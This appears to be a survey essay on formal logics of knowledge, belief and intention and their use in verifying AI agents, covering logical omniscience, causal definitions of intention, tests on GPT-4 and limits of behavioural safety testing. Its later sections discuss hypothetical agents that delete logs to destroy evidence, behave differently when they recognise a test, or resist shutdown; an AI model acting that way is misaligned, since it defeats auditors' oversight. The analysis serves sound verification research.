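According to *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection*, dropping positive introspection from Stalnaker's axioms leaves the logic of belief unchanged. The logic does change in a system that keeps only the truth law, the usual distribution and necessitation, and the S4.2 condition, and defines belief as not knowing that one doesn't know. In that system, an agent can believe p and believe q without believing "p and q".

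The transparency axioms are also strong assumptions, since they imply that an agent is never uncertain or mistaken about what it believes. That claim would need evidence for a trained network, because the network's reports and behaviour can depend on different parts of its input.

### Knowing everything that follows

All these logics make agents logically omniscient, as the following argument shows:

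1. An agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every world the agent can't rule out.
2. These worlds obey the laws of logic and arithmetic, so anything that follows from statements true in a world is also true there.
3. The agent knows the statements p₁ to pₙ.
4. The statement q follows from p₁ to pₙ.
5. Therefore, the agent knows q.

Replacing "can't rule out" with "takes seriously" gives the same argument for belief. The argument is valid, and lines 3 and 4 only describe a case, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to change line 1 or line 2. Changing either is awkward because a rational agent should be able to take a single easy step of reasoning. Artemov and Kuznets (2014) point out in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility* that even the longest proof consists of easy steps, so an agent that took every such step would know how to play chess perfectly if it knew the rules.

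The problem becomes practical when developers want to prove that a system doesn't know a secret. Suppose the secret is a company's private key, and the system holds the matching public encryption key. In RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, the public key contains a number N that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who has the primes can calculate the private key. In a toy version, N could be 3233, which is 53 × 61. A real N often has more than 600 digits, and we can assume the system has no feasible way to factor it.

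The public key is part of the system's local state, so N is the same in every situation that looks the same to the system. Arithmetic is also the same in all of them, so if N is 3233, its smaller prime factor is always 53. By the possible-worlds definition, the system therefore knows that the smaller factor is 53. With an N of realistic size, it knows every digit of both primes. Under this definition, the claim "the system does not know the private key" is false, and it would also be false of a pocket calculator that displayed N.

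### Four ways to limit what an agent knows

Logicians have proposed several repairs. Four of them change the definition of knowledge as follows:

| Repair | The agent knows p when | Line it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | p is true in every world the agent considers possible, and p is on a list of statements it is aware of | 1 |
| Impossible worlds | p is true in every world the agent considers possible, and some of these worlds may break the laws of logic | 2 |
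| Algorithmic knowledge | the agent's algorithm answers "Yes" when given p and the agent's local state | 1 |
| Justification logic | the agent accepts a reason that justifies p and is good enough for knowledge | 1 |

If the developers leave "the smaller factor is 53" off the awareness list, the safety claim becomes true, but only because they left the statement off. Halpern and Pucella show that if the agent may consider no world possible, awareness lists can make any finite set of statements exactly what the agent knows, so no law of knowledge holds unless the modeller adds conditions. A common condition is to decide which basic concepts the agent has and list every statement made from them. This works for agents that have never heard of something, but it fails for the key. A system that can ask whether the smaller factor is 53 has all the concepts it needs, so the statement goes on the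 list and the system counts as knowing it.

Awareness is more useful when nobody knows how an agent computes. In Halpern and Pucella's example, Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message. Alice doesn't need a theory of Eve's methods to assign probabilities to worlds where Eve is aware of the contents and worlds where she isn't.

The modeller can add **impossible worlds**, such as one where the smaller factor of 3233 is 47 and another where it is 59. The system can't rule these out, so it doesn't know the factor. This fits the system better than an awareness model does, because the system can consider the question but is uncertain of the answer.

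Deciding which impossible worlds to include is hard. If the system understands multiplication, it is hard to see how it could take seriously a world where 47 divides 3233. For a similar problem about prime numbers, Halpern and Pucella suggest leaving the details of multiplication out of the description of each world and using a simple test to remove the worlds that the agent can easily recognise as impossible. For the key, the test could be to try dividing N by every number up to a million. This would reveal the factors of 3233 but not those of a suitably chosen 600-digit number. A longer test would remove more worlds, so the developers have to justify where the test stops, and by that point they are describing an algorithm.

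**Algorithmic knowledge.** *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* (Halpern and Pucella, 2012) keeps K for the information in an agent's state and adds an operator X for what the agent can compute. X p is true when the agent's algorithm answers "Yes" to p. The algorithm can also answer "No", or "?" if it lacks the resources to decide. It is sound if K p is true whenever it answers "Yes" to p and false whenever it answers "No". The safety claim is then about what the system can compute, and it can be true even though the system knows the factors in the sense of K.

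The wording still needs care, because a system that can't factor N can easily check a proposed factor. For example, dividing 3233 by 53 leaves no remainder. So if the developers ask about "the smaller factor is 53", the question contains the secret and the algorithm may correctly answer "Yes". It is better to ask about one digit at a time, such as "the last digit of the smaller factor is 3". An algorithm can answer all such questions if and only if it can find the factor.

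A theorem about X also depends on having the right algorithm. The Dolev–Yao model, a standard model in computer security, gives an attacker an algorithm that takes messages apart and decrypts them with keys the attacker already has. Halpern and Pucella describe the Duck-Duck-Goose protocol, in which an agent sends the bits of its secret key one by one, so anyone who knows the protocol and intercepts the bits has the key. The Dolev–Yao algorithm doesn't put the bits together, so the secret wrongly appears safe under X, even though the attacker knows the key under K.

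A trained network is itself the algorithm, so showing that it never produces the factor means proving something about all its weights. Developers could instead try to prove that no algorithm running within some time limit produces the factor. They would then have to assume that factoring is hard, which cryptographers rely on but nobody has proved.

Artemov and Kuznets compare awareness, impossible worlds and algorithmic knowledge to filters on what the agent knows. They argue that such filters typically leave the agent either too irrational or still too close to omniscient. For example, an algorithm that returns "Yes" for p and for "p implies q" may return "?" for q, even though the missing step is trivial.

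In justification logic, the formula t : p means that the reason t justifies p (Artemov, Fitting and Studer, *Justification Logic*, 2011). If s justifies "p implies q" and t justifies p, then the combined reason [s · t] justifies q. Each step makes the reason longer, so the formula shows how much reasoning went into the conclusion. Many versions also have an operation "!" that turns a reason into a check of that reason, which *The Complexity of Satisfiability in Non-Iterated and Iterated Probabilistic Logics* (2017) compares to a tutor verifying a student's proof.

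Artemov and colleagues apply the logic to a puzzle about a driver in an area full of fake barns, none of them red. The driver sees a real red barn and knows that it is a red barn. Its shape alone wouldn't give knowledge that it is a barn, since the fakes have the same shape. With K alone these judgements conflict, because anyone who knows that something is a red barn also knows that it is a barn. Including the reasons removes the conflict, because the driver's knowledge that it is a barn comes from knowing that it is a red barn, while the shape alone supports only belief.

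In the encryption key example, a short justification exists, but the system hasn't found it. For 3233 the justification is the multiplication 53 × 61 = 3233, and a real N has a short one too. *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications* (2017) therefore counts a statement as known only if the agent accepts a justification for it and the justification is of a kind that produces knowledge. But if the system accepts the basic rules of arithmetic and every combination of reasons it accepts, it also accepts the multiplication and again counts as knowing the secret, so the modeller has to limit which combinations count.

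Artëmov and Kuznets's earlier paper, *Logical omniscience as a computational complexity problem*, proposes a test for omniscience. An agent passes, meaning it is not omniscient, if for every valid claim of the form "the agent knows p", some method finds a proof of p in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the whole claim. Agents in the major modal logics of knowledge fail. Those in justification logics pass because the claim t : p contains the reason t, so a conclusion that takes a lot of reasoning also takes a long formula to state. However, the test measures the work of checking a given reason, while the developers want to know whether the system can find one.

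Algorithmic knowledge, X, comes closest to what the developers mean by "doesn't know the private key". K is still useful, because if a system lacks K p, no sound algorithm working from the same local state can give it X p. But when the local state already determines a secret, as it does here, X is needed to express that the system doesn't know it.

### Degrees of belief

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and an agent's credences should obey the laws of probability. The lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961, shows that defining "believes p" as "has a credence in p of at least 99%" doesn't fit the logics above.

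Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. The agent's credence that ticket 1 will lose is 99.9%, so it believes that ticket 1 will lose. It believes the same of every other ticket. If its beliefs are closed under conjunction, meaning that it believes "p and q" whenever it believes p and believes q, then it believes that all the tickets will lose. But it is also certain that one will win, so it believes a contradiction, which KD45 forbids.

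Raising the threshold to any t below 100% doesn't help, because a lottery with at least 1/(1 − t) tickets creates the same problem. A threshold of 100% avoids the paradox, because a conjunction of finitely many certainties is certain, but then the agent believes very little about an unreliable world. Anyone who keeps a lower threshold has to give up closure under conjunction.

For an AI agent, it is often right to drop the rule that believing each of several claims means believing that they are all true. Suppose the backup agent makes 1,000 deletions, each with an independent 99.9% chance of having been approved by the operator. If that chance is high enough to count as belief, the agent can reasonably believe that each deletion was approved, but the probability that all of them were is only about 37%. A developer who proves that the agent deletes only what it believes, in this sense, the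 operator has approved hasn't shown that there will probably be no unapproved deletions.

Belief in Stalnaker's logic is closed under conjunction, so it can't be a credence above such a threshold. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* finds that even the variant without this closure doesn't support a probabilistic interpretation.

Credences don't remove logical omniscience either. If N is 3233, the smaller factor is 53 in every possible world, so the system's credence in this is 1. Halpern and Pucella show that awareness doesn't change that. The credence is still 1 even if the system is unaware of the statement that it is 1. Adding impossible worlds allows other credences. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so a system that knows nothing else about the factors of a large N ending in 3 could give each of these digits a credence of ¼ as the last digit of the smaller factor. But if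 the modeller also allows worlds where p and not-p are both true, or neither is, the credences in p and not-p may add up to more or less than 1.

### Knowledge and probability for language-model agents

*Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes actions and a separate program, the Guard, permits or refuses them. The formal model covers agents that call each other in pairs and swap all the secrets they know. If the rule is that a may call b only when a doesn't yet know b's secret, the Guard permits the first call between a and b and refuses a second one.

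Each agent gives a positive weight to every possible history of calls. Its credence in p is the total weight of the histories that fit what it has observed and make p true, divided by the total weight of all the histories that fit. Knowing p means having a credence of exactly 1 in p. Since every history has some weight, this requires p to be true in all the histories that fit, just as under the possible-worlds definition. From this, Nasiri and colleagues prove that changing the weights never changes the Guard's decisions, as long as every weight stays positive. The language model therefore can't get an action past the Guard by being more confident.

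A similar Guard for the backup agent would permit a deletion only if the agent knew that the operator had approved it. If any history with a forged approval fit the agent's observations, the Guard would block the deletion, however small that history's weight. Nasiri and colleagues don't allow weights of zero, but if the modeller gave such histories zero weight, a credence of 1 would be a KD45 belief, with the histories of nonzero weight as W′. The agent's belief that the operator had approved would then be false whenever somebody had forged the approval.

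Nasiri and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can always decide whether to permit a call if the rule concerns who has which secret and what individual agents know about that. The result doesn't cover rules about what one agent knows of another's knowledge, or rules with thresholds such as "a credence of at least 99%". They also show that if a goal is at most B steps away, the language model proposes a useful call with probability at least ε each time, and no other call undoes progress, then the agents reach the goal after at most B/ε proposals on average. With three steps to go and a 10% chance each time, the bound is 30 proposals.

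The work so far consists of a design and theorems, without experiments. It ascribes knowledge based on call histories recorded by ordinary software, so the theorems would hold whatever the language model's network contained.

### What a belief formula leaves out

The formula B p doesn't describe how an agent stores a belief. One agent might store "the operator has approved" in a database, and another only as a pattern of activations. If W′ contains the same worlds for both agents, the same belief formulas are true of them. A developer who wants to find and correct a false belief needs more detail, such as a proposition about what a particular file contains.

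The formula also doesn't show whether the agent uses the belief when it acts. Suppose the operator always approves before midnight, the message always arrives, and the agent's program deletes the backup at midnight without reading its messages. The claim "the agent deletes only when it believes the operator has approved" is true, although the belief has no effect on the deletion. To express that a belief affects an action, the modeller needs a counterfactual about what the agent would have done without the belief, and K and B don't supply one.

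Finally, the modeller chooses the basic propositions from which every belief in the model is built. Aucher notes that epistemic logic usually assumes a modeller with perfect access to the agent's state of mind, which nobody has for a trained network. A modeller might write B approved for an agent whose own category is "a message from the operator's account that contains the word yes". In most runs the two coincide, but the agent would also count "yes, I saw your question" as approval. The modeller can add a proposition for the agent's category, but only after discovering what it is.

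## Goals and intentions

An agent that deletes log files may know that doing so frees disk space and destroys evidence. An auditor can't use the operators K and B to determine which effect the agent intended, because both effects occur in every world where the agent deletes the files. The auditor needs a definition of intention under which an agent can foresee an effect without intending it.

### The side-effect problem

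In possible-worlds semantics, a simple definition is that an agent intends whatever is true in all of its chosen worlds, which are the worlds where events go the way it has decided they should. An agent shouldn't choose what it believes to be impossible, so its chosen worlds should be among those it believes are possible.

Now suppose a patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that the filling will hurt:

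1. The tooth gets filled in every chosen world.
2. The patient takes every chosen world seriously.
3. In every world the patient takes seriously, a filling hurts.
4. So there is pain in every chosen world, and by the definition the patient intends the pain.

But the patient doesn't intend the pain. If the dentist offers an anaesthetic, the patient accepts it and doesn't look for another way to feel pain. Under this definition, any agent that knowingly destroys evidence while freeing disk space would count as intending to destroy it.

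### Intention as a persistent goal

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), accept this argument for goals, which they define as whatever is true in all the chosen worlds. They require more of an intention. An agent has p as a persistent goal if:

- it believes that p is false now;
- in all its chosen worlds, p is false now and becomes true later;
- it doesn't give up this goal until it believes either that p has come true or that p never will.

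An agent intends an action if it has the persistent goal of doing the action while believing, just beforehand, that it is about to do it. Requiring this belief rules out accidents. In an old philosophical example that Ward, MacDermott and colleagues retell in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't believe he was about to kill his uncle, so he didn't do what he intended.

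In the dentist example, pain is still a goal, but it need not be persistent. A patient who hears about the anaesthetic stops expecting pain and drops that goal, while still wanting the filling. The patient doesn't believe that the pain has happened or that it never will, since there are other ways to get hurt. Dropping the goal without either belief breaks the third condition, so intending the filling doesn't logically imply having the pain as a persistent goal.

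However, the third condition depends on what the agent goes on to do. Suppose nobody mentions an anaesthetic, and the patient expects pain until it arrives. This patient never drops the goal early, so the pain meets all three conditions. Yet both patients had the same attitude to pain when they booked the appointment, and they differ only in what the dentist told them. To get both cases right, the definition would have to cover what the second patient would have done if offered an anaesthetic.

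### Separate worlds for belief, desire and intention

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff give an agent three sets of worlds, one each for its beliefs, desires (which they call goals) and intentions. Each world is a tree whose branches are possible futures. Every belief tree must contain a goal tree, which may have fewer branches, and every goal tree must contain an intention tree in the same way. So if an agent intends to have some option that leads to p, it believes that such an option exists.

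The converse isn't required: an intention tree need not fit inside any belief tree. This is how the logic blocks the side effect. In the following model, the goal trees are the same as the intention trees:

| Tree | What happens in it |
|---|---|
| Belief tree | Going to the dentist brings a filling and pain; staying at home brings neither |
| Intention tree 1 | The patient goes and gets a filling and pain |
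| Intention tree 2 | The patient goes and gets a filling without pain |

The patient intends the filling, which happens in both intention trees, but not the pain, which happens in only one. The belief tree contains intention tree 1, so the model meets the requirement. The patient can therefore believe that fillings always hurt and intend a filling without intending the pain.

But the logic does not require intention tree 2. The modeller adds it to get the right answer, much as a modeller can leave a statement off an awareness list. Adding trees can also remove too many intentions. If the modeller adds one where the tooth gets filled without a visit to the dentist, the patient intends the filling but not the visit, despite believing that the visit is necessary. So the logic allows the right verdict about side effects but does not distinguish a side effect from a necessary step. An agent also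 still intends everything that follows logically from what it intends, so one form of the problem remains.

In GOAL, a programmer can leave the pain out of the agent's goal base. For trained systems, Ward and colleagues object that belief-desire-intention frameworks usually treat intention as a basic notion and don't combine easily with statistical learning.

### Intention as a reason for acting

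Causal definitions of intention start from a counterfactual test. An agent acted in order to get an effect if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had the effect been certain to happen anyway.

If the patient values a filled tooth at 10 and the pain at −2, going to the dentist is worth 8 and staying at home is worth 0.

| What would happen anyway | Value of staying at home | Does the patient intend it by going? |
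|---|---|---|
| The tooth gets filled | 10 | Yes, since 10 is at least 8 |
| The patient feels pain | −2 | No |
| The dentist drills, which leads to both | 8 | Yes, since 8 is at least 8 |

This distinguishes the drilling, which is a means, from the pain, which is a side effect.

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner gave a definition of this kind in 2018, which Ward and colleagues restate for causal influence diagrams. Let π be the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative policy. The agent intends to influence a set of variables X if X is part of some set Y for which

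expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ when the variables in Y take the values that π would have given them,

and no smaller part of Y satisfies the inequality. The set Y allows for several reasons that are too weak individually. Requiring it to be as small as possible keeps out side effects. For example, fixing both the filled tooth and the pain makes staying at home worth 8, which satisfies the inequality, but fixing the filled tooth alone is enough, so the pain drops out.

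For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent intends to bring about a particular value of X if it intends to influence X, the value can occur under its policy, and no other value that can occur is better for the agent. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) develop a framework for several interacting agents that covers the causal models behind such definitions.

Ward and colleagues show that the last condition gives wrong answers when luck affects the outcome. In their example, a recommender algorithm scores whenever a user keeps watching, so it shows users addictive content. Some users fall asleep with the app running. This is the best outcome for the algorithm, but it can't influence who falls asleep. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends users to watch only when they are asleep.

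Ward and colleagues therefore define intention separately for each setting, or way the random factors can turn out. They fix an outcome only in some settings, and require that set of settings to be as small as possible too. Fixing "the user watches" makes no difference when the user is asleep, so the definition excludes those settings. The algorithm therefore intends users to watch only in settings where its content makes them watch. Ward and colleagues prove in general that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

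They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path of arrows from its decision through that outcome to its utility. If no path leads from "evidence lost" to the agent's utility, the agent doesn't intend to lose evidence, whatever numbers the diagram contains. This result could support a machine-checked guarantee, but the diagram has to represent the agent's own beliefs and utility, which nobody can simply read off a trained network. A path makes the intention possible, not certain. A robot that has to resist being switched off in order to fetch coffee does intend to resist, by this definition.

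### Two agents that delete log files

Suppose two agents delete log files, and doing so lowers each agent's utility by 1. The space agent gains 10 when disk space is free, and the evidence agent gains 10 when the evidence in the logs is gone. Deleting the files frees the space and removes the evidence, so either agent's total utility is 9 if it deletes them and 0 if it keeps them.

If the space were free anyway, keeping the files would be worth 10 to the space agent, so it intends to free space. If the evidence were gone anyway, keeping the files would still be worth 0 to that agent, so it doesn't intend to destroy evidence. The evidence agent intends to destroy evidence but doesn't intend to free space. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives the same results as Ward and colleagues' here, because deleting the files is certain to have both effects.

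An auditor who sees only ordinary deletions gets the same log from both agents, however many deletions there are. To separate them, the auditor needs a case where deletion is no longer necessary for one of the effects, for example a disk that already has free space. A third agent, which gains 5 from each effect, shows how carefully the auditor has to interpret such a case:

| Situation | Space agent | Evidence agent | Agent with both motives |
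|---|---|---|---|
| Neither effect has happened | Deletes (9 against 0) | Deletes (9 against 0) | Deletes (9 against 0) |
| Space is already free | Keeps (9 against 10) | Deletes (9 against 0) | Deletes (9 against 5) |
| Evidence is already gone | Deletes (9 against 0) | Keeps (9 against 10) | Deletes (9 against 5) |
| Both | Keeps (9 against 10) | Keeps (9 against 10) | Keeps (9 against 10) |

The agent with both motives intends to free space under the definition, but it still deletes files when the space is already free. So if an agent still takes an action after the auditor has guaranteed one of its effects, this shows only that the effect wasn't a sufficient reason by itself.

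The penalty of 1 for deleting files also matters, because without it the space agent would gain 10 whether or not it deleted them once the disk had space, and it might delete them out of indifference. Ward and colleagues handle this in their behavioural definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone guarantees that outcome. They prove that this definition agrees with the one based on beliefs and utility if the agent chooses the best policy after every intervention and prefers its original policy to an alternative only when the original is strictly better.

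### Tests on a game-playing agent and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game where the player has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put the coin in front of the trained agent, the agent still went to the end of the level, a case of goal misgeneralisation. Its policy didn't change although the coin was guaranteed, so collecting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by the definition it intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues note that a full test would check every combination of outcomes, which is infeasible.

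They also tried the definition on GPT-4, a language model from 2023, by adding a sentence that guaranteed some outcome and looking for a change in the meaning of the reply:

| Situation | What they added or changed | What GPT-4 did | Outcome it intends, by the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user may be having a heart attack and asks about aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | Stopped urging a call for help and recommended aspirin | The user gets emergency help |
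| GPT-4 has to make the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | Stopped hinting | The user says "banana" |
| The same | The user says "apple" | Kept hinting | Not that the user says "apple" |
| The user will say "banana" only after "monkey" | The user says "monkey" | Moved on to "banana" | The user says "monkey", as a step |
| A user wants French instructions for the explosive C-4 translated | The user already knows how to make C-4 | Refused, after translating them before | The user knows how to make C-4 |

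The "apple" case is a useful control because it shows that GPT-4 didn't react to just any change in the prompt. The last result is suspicious. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the text as instructions for C-4 until the user named the explosive, in which case it didn't intend to teach anyone to make it. Or it may have recognised the text all along and weighed helpfulness against harm differently once the word appeared.

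The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and revealed the text's subject to the model. A prompt that named C-4 without saying that the user knew how to make it would help to separate these effects. The sentence about the ambulance has a similar problem, since it changes which advice is most useful. These demonstrations use individual conversations, so they show how to apply the definition but provide little evidence about GPT-4's intentions in general.

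### The same behaviour from different goals

An agent that guarantees an outcome reveals its goal only if the observer knows what the agent believes. Suppose a third party gives the auditor an agent that wants to preserve evidence but falsely believes that "delete" moves logs to a safe archive and that the logs will otherwise be overwritten. This agent deletes the files in the ordinary case and when space is already free. It keeps them when the evidence is already gone, because it can no longer save anything. The evidence agent behaves the same way but wants to destroy the evidence. The auditor could distinguish the two by explaining what "delete" does, but only if the auditor has thought of this mistake. As Levine points out, an observer can't recover both a goal and a world model from behaviour without further assumptions, since many pairs of goals and models produce the same behaviour.

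Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, proves a theorem about safety tests that observe only behaviour. A test can cover only a finite set H of interaction histories. Each hypothesis θ about the model's alignment, for example about its goals, determines a policy, which may also depend on clues about whether the model is being tested. According to the theorem, if two hypotheses θ and θ′ give the same policy on every history in H, whatever the clues, but different policies on some histories outside H, then no test restricted to H can distinguish them.

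The proof is that every action during the test has the same probability under both hypotheses, so every possible set of test results does too. Any rule for judging the results must therefore treat the two hypotheses alike.

The premise that the two hypotheses produce identical behaviour in every tested situation already contains most of the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the components are well known and that the theorem applies only if such pairs of hypotheses exist. The proof doesn't use the clues and would also work for a model that had none, but the clues make the premise more plausible. For example, an evidence agent that recognises tests could keep the logs whenever an auditor has just freed some space, and delete them on similar disks in real use.

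Santos-Grueiro's definition of verification is also very strict. A test verifies a hypothesis only if no other hypothesis would produce the same results, so it couldn't verify either of two harmless agents that differ only in how they name files outside the test. To know that an agent is safe, a developer only has to establish that every hypothesis compatible with the results is harmless. The theorem doesn't show that this is impossible, but it does mean that the developer needs assumptions about behaviour outside the test. Santos-Grueiro recommends using tests to narrow down the hypotheses, as the case with free disk space does for the log agents.

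### How far observed behaviour limits future behaviour

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much an observer can predict under stronger assumptions. It assumes that the agent maximises a utility the observer can measure and has correct beliefs about what each decision leads to in its training environment. The observer doesn't know which causal model the agent uses to predict what will happen outside that environment.

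In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. B works for all of these patients and A works for half of them, so at this blood pressure B helps 40% of all patients and A helps 20%. The developers now want to use the system for patients who take another drug that puts everyone at this level. Nobody has seen how the treatments work at this level for the other 60%.

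If A works for all of those 60% and B for none, A helps 80% of patients and B helps 40%. If the reverse is true, B helps 100% and A helps 20%. B's advantage therefore lies between −40 and +80 percentage points. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit all the training data. An agent with one model would choose A and an agent with the other would choose B, so the observer can't predict the choice.

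For a treatment that either works or doesn't, and with no further information about the patient, their condition for ruling out A is

P(B works and z) > P(A works and z) + 1 − P(z),

where z is the new blood pressure level and the probabilities come from training. The left side is the worst case for B, and the right side is the best case for A. In the example, 0.4 is not greater than 0.2 + 0.6. If instead 90% of training patients had this level, and B worked for 80% of them and A for 40%, then 0.72 would be greater than 0.36 + 0.1, and the observer could rule out A. The condition is exact: if no alternative to A satisfies it, some model that fits the data makes A at least as good as any alternative.

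The bounds get weaker as the observer knows less:

- If the agent learns that some part of the environment has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.
- If the agent's beliefs about the training environment may be slightly wrong, the lower limit on B's advantage falls from −40 to −55 points in one calculation.
- If the agent pursues an unknown goal of its own instead of the measured utility, the observer can't infer anything. If success by the measured standard also counts as success by the agent's standard at least 90% of the time, the lower limit is −64 points.

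Bellot and colleagues also consider whether an AI system intends to be fair. They define this as the system's own model predicting the same expected utility if a person's protected attribute, such as gender, were changed. They prove that observed behaviour is always compatible with a difference of zero, so an observer can never conclude that the system intends to be unfair. But the range of possible differences always has a width of 1, the whole scale of utility, so the observer can't conclude that the system is close to fair either.

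Experiments in more environments narrow the bounds. A trial that set everyone's blood pressure to the new level would show directly how well each treatment works at that level, and an agent that learned from the trial would have correct beliefs about this. For the log agents, the equivalent experiment is to free disk space. Neither experiment helps if the agent recognises it and behaves differently as a result.

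### What internal evidence adds

Researchers can also look inside the network, which may show whether an agent failed because it had a different goal or because it had false beliefs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-20b to move to a goal square in grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, showing it the whole grid as text. They trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The best probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares, and its estimates of the model's and the goal's positions were off by less than two steps on average.

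Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many of the failures come from an inaccurate map and not from failing to pursue the goal. This distinction would be valuable because it can't be drawn from behaviour alone.

The evidence that the model acts on the reconstructed map is still weak. Several of the four moves may be equally good in an open grid, so some wrong moves will match an inaccurate map by luck. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the reconstructed map (about 87% against 82.5%), which is surprising if the model acts on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reconstructing the map from only the most likely square at each position. Allowing several candidate squares improves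 the fit, but also makes it easier for any move to count as right. They also replaced activations to make the model act as if the goal or its own position had moved, but its choices changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at certain places in the text.

The behavioural part of the study also found what looks like an unintended goal. When a grid contained a useless key and no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games.

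### Machine reasoning about double effect

For some agents, a computer has proved claims about intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, formalised an ethical principle that permits some harmful actions if the harm is only a side effect. In their version, an action is permissible if:

1. it isn't forbidden;
2. its benefits exceed its harms by more than a set threshold;
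3. the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones;
4. the bad effects aren't a means to the good ones;
5. the agent would rather not be in a situation that calls for the action.

They used a logic with operators for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation, and defined these operators by rules of proof instead of sets of possible worlds. Their automatic prover, ShadowProver, alternates between applying these rules and calling an ordinary first-order prover, from which it hides the contents of each operator. Otherwise, the ordinary prover could combine "the agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer" with "Moe owns the knife" and wrongly conclude that the agent knows Moe is the killer.

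The formalisation was tested on two trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In the first, the agent can switch it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can stop it by pushing someone in front of it, which kills that person. To test whether a bad effect is a means to the good one, the program removes the statements about the people or things involved in the bad effect and checks whether the good effect still follows. Switching still saves the two people if no one is on the other track, but nothing stops the trolley if no one is pushed in front of it. The program therefore permitted switching and rejected pushing. The prover checked the conditions on prohibition and intention for both cases in 0.57 seconds, and the condition on means took less than half a second per case.

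To get these results, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had to stipulate nearly everything about the agent's mind and values. They set the value of each death at −1 and the threshold at 0.5, and stated as a premise that the agent ought to save the two people. They derived the agent's intention from a rule: if an agent knows what situation it is in, has an obligation in that situation and believes it has that obligation, it intends to fulfil it. So the prover didn't reveal what the agent intended. An agent that accepted the obligation but wanted to kill the person on the other track would satisfy the same rule.

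The condition that the agent intends no bad effects is even easier to satisfy by mistake. In the formalisation, it means that nobody can prove from the premises that the agent intends a bad effect, so the evidence agent passes if the premises don't mention its wish to destroy evidence. The formalisation also leaves out the fifth condition, because that condition requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

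*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) sketches an algorithm to automate more proofs in the same logic, which researchers have also used to model virtue ethics and weakness of will. The algorithm would not supply the missing premises. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that a complete black box would be impossible to verify, because their method needs the system's intentions as input, and asking the system for them means trusting it to answer honestly. A classical planning program is easier to verify, because someone gives it an explicit goal and can copy that goal into the premises as its intention.

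## Proofs about agent programs with explicit beliefs and goals

Agent programming languages such as GOAL represent beliefs and goals as explicit data, so a computer can check a claim about what an agent believes or intends much as it would check a claim about an account balance. Unless stated otherwise, "beliefs" and "goals" in this section mean this programmed data.

### Model checking the rescue robots

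Model checking produced the first practical results. In *Model checking agent programming languages* (2011), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe AJPF, which extends a tool that explores every possible execution of a Java program. They also wrote a Java toolkit for building interpreters of agent languages, so AJPF can check the agent program itself as it runs. Most model checkers need a separate model of the program. They included beliefs and intentions in AJPF's specification language to verify why an agent acts as well as what it does.

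AJPF defines the mental operators by looking things up in the agent's state:

- B f is true if f follows from the agent's beliefs, using the inference rules of its programming language.
- G f is true if f is in the agent's set of goals.
- I f is true if f is in the set of goals and the agent has selected a plan for achieving it.

An intention is thus a goal with a plan attached. The side-effect problem doesn't arise, because an effect outside the set of goals can't be an intention, even if the agent is certain it will happen.

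Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, used AJPF on two simulated robots that look for people in collapsed buildings. One robot searches a grid, square by square, and sends a message when it finds someone. The other goes to that square and lifts the rubble. They verified this property of the lifting robot, where ◇ means "eventually":

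B human(X, Y) → ◇(I free(human) ∨ B free(human))

If the robot believes that there is a person at position (X, Y), then eventually it either intends to free the person or believes that the person is free. This is expected, because one rule in the program adds the goal of freeing the person as soon as the belief appears. But the checker tries all combinations of sensor readings and messages, so it would have found any case where another rule prevented this.

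The property doesn't depend on whether anyone is actually under the rubble or ever gets out. Dennis and colleagues give two reasons for verifying beliefs instead of facts. First, a model of the rubble, the motors and the sensors would contain many assumptions in its code that the people relying on the result would never see. Second, such an agent often replaces a human operator, so the main question is whether it makes the decisions a good operator would make with the same information. They therefore replace "nothing bad ever happens" with □B ¬bad, where □ means "always" and B means "the agent believes".

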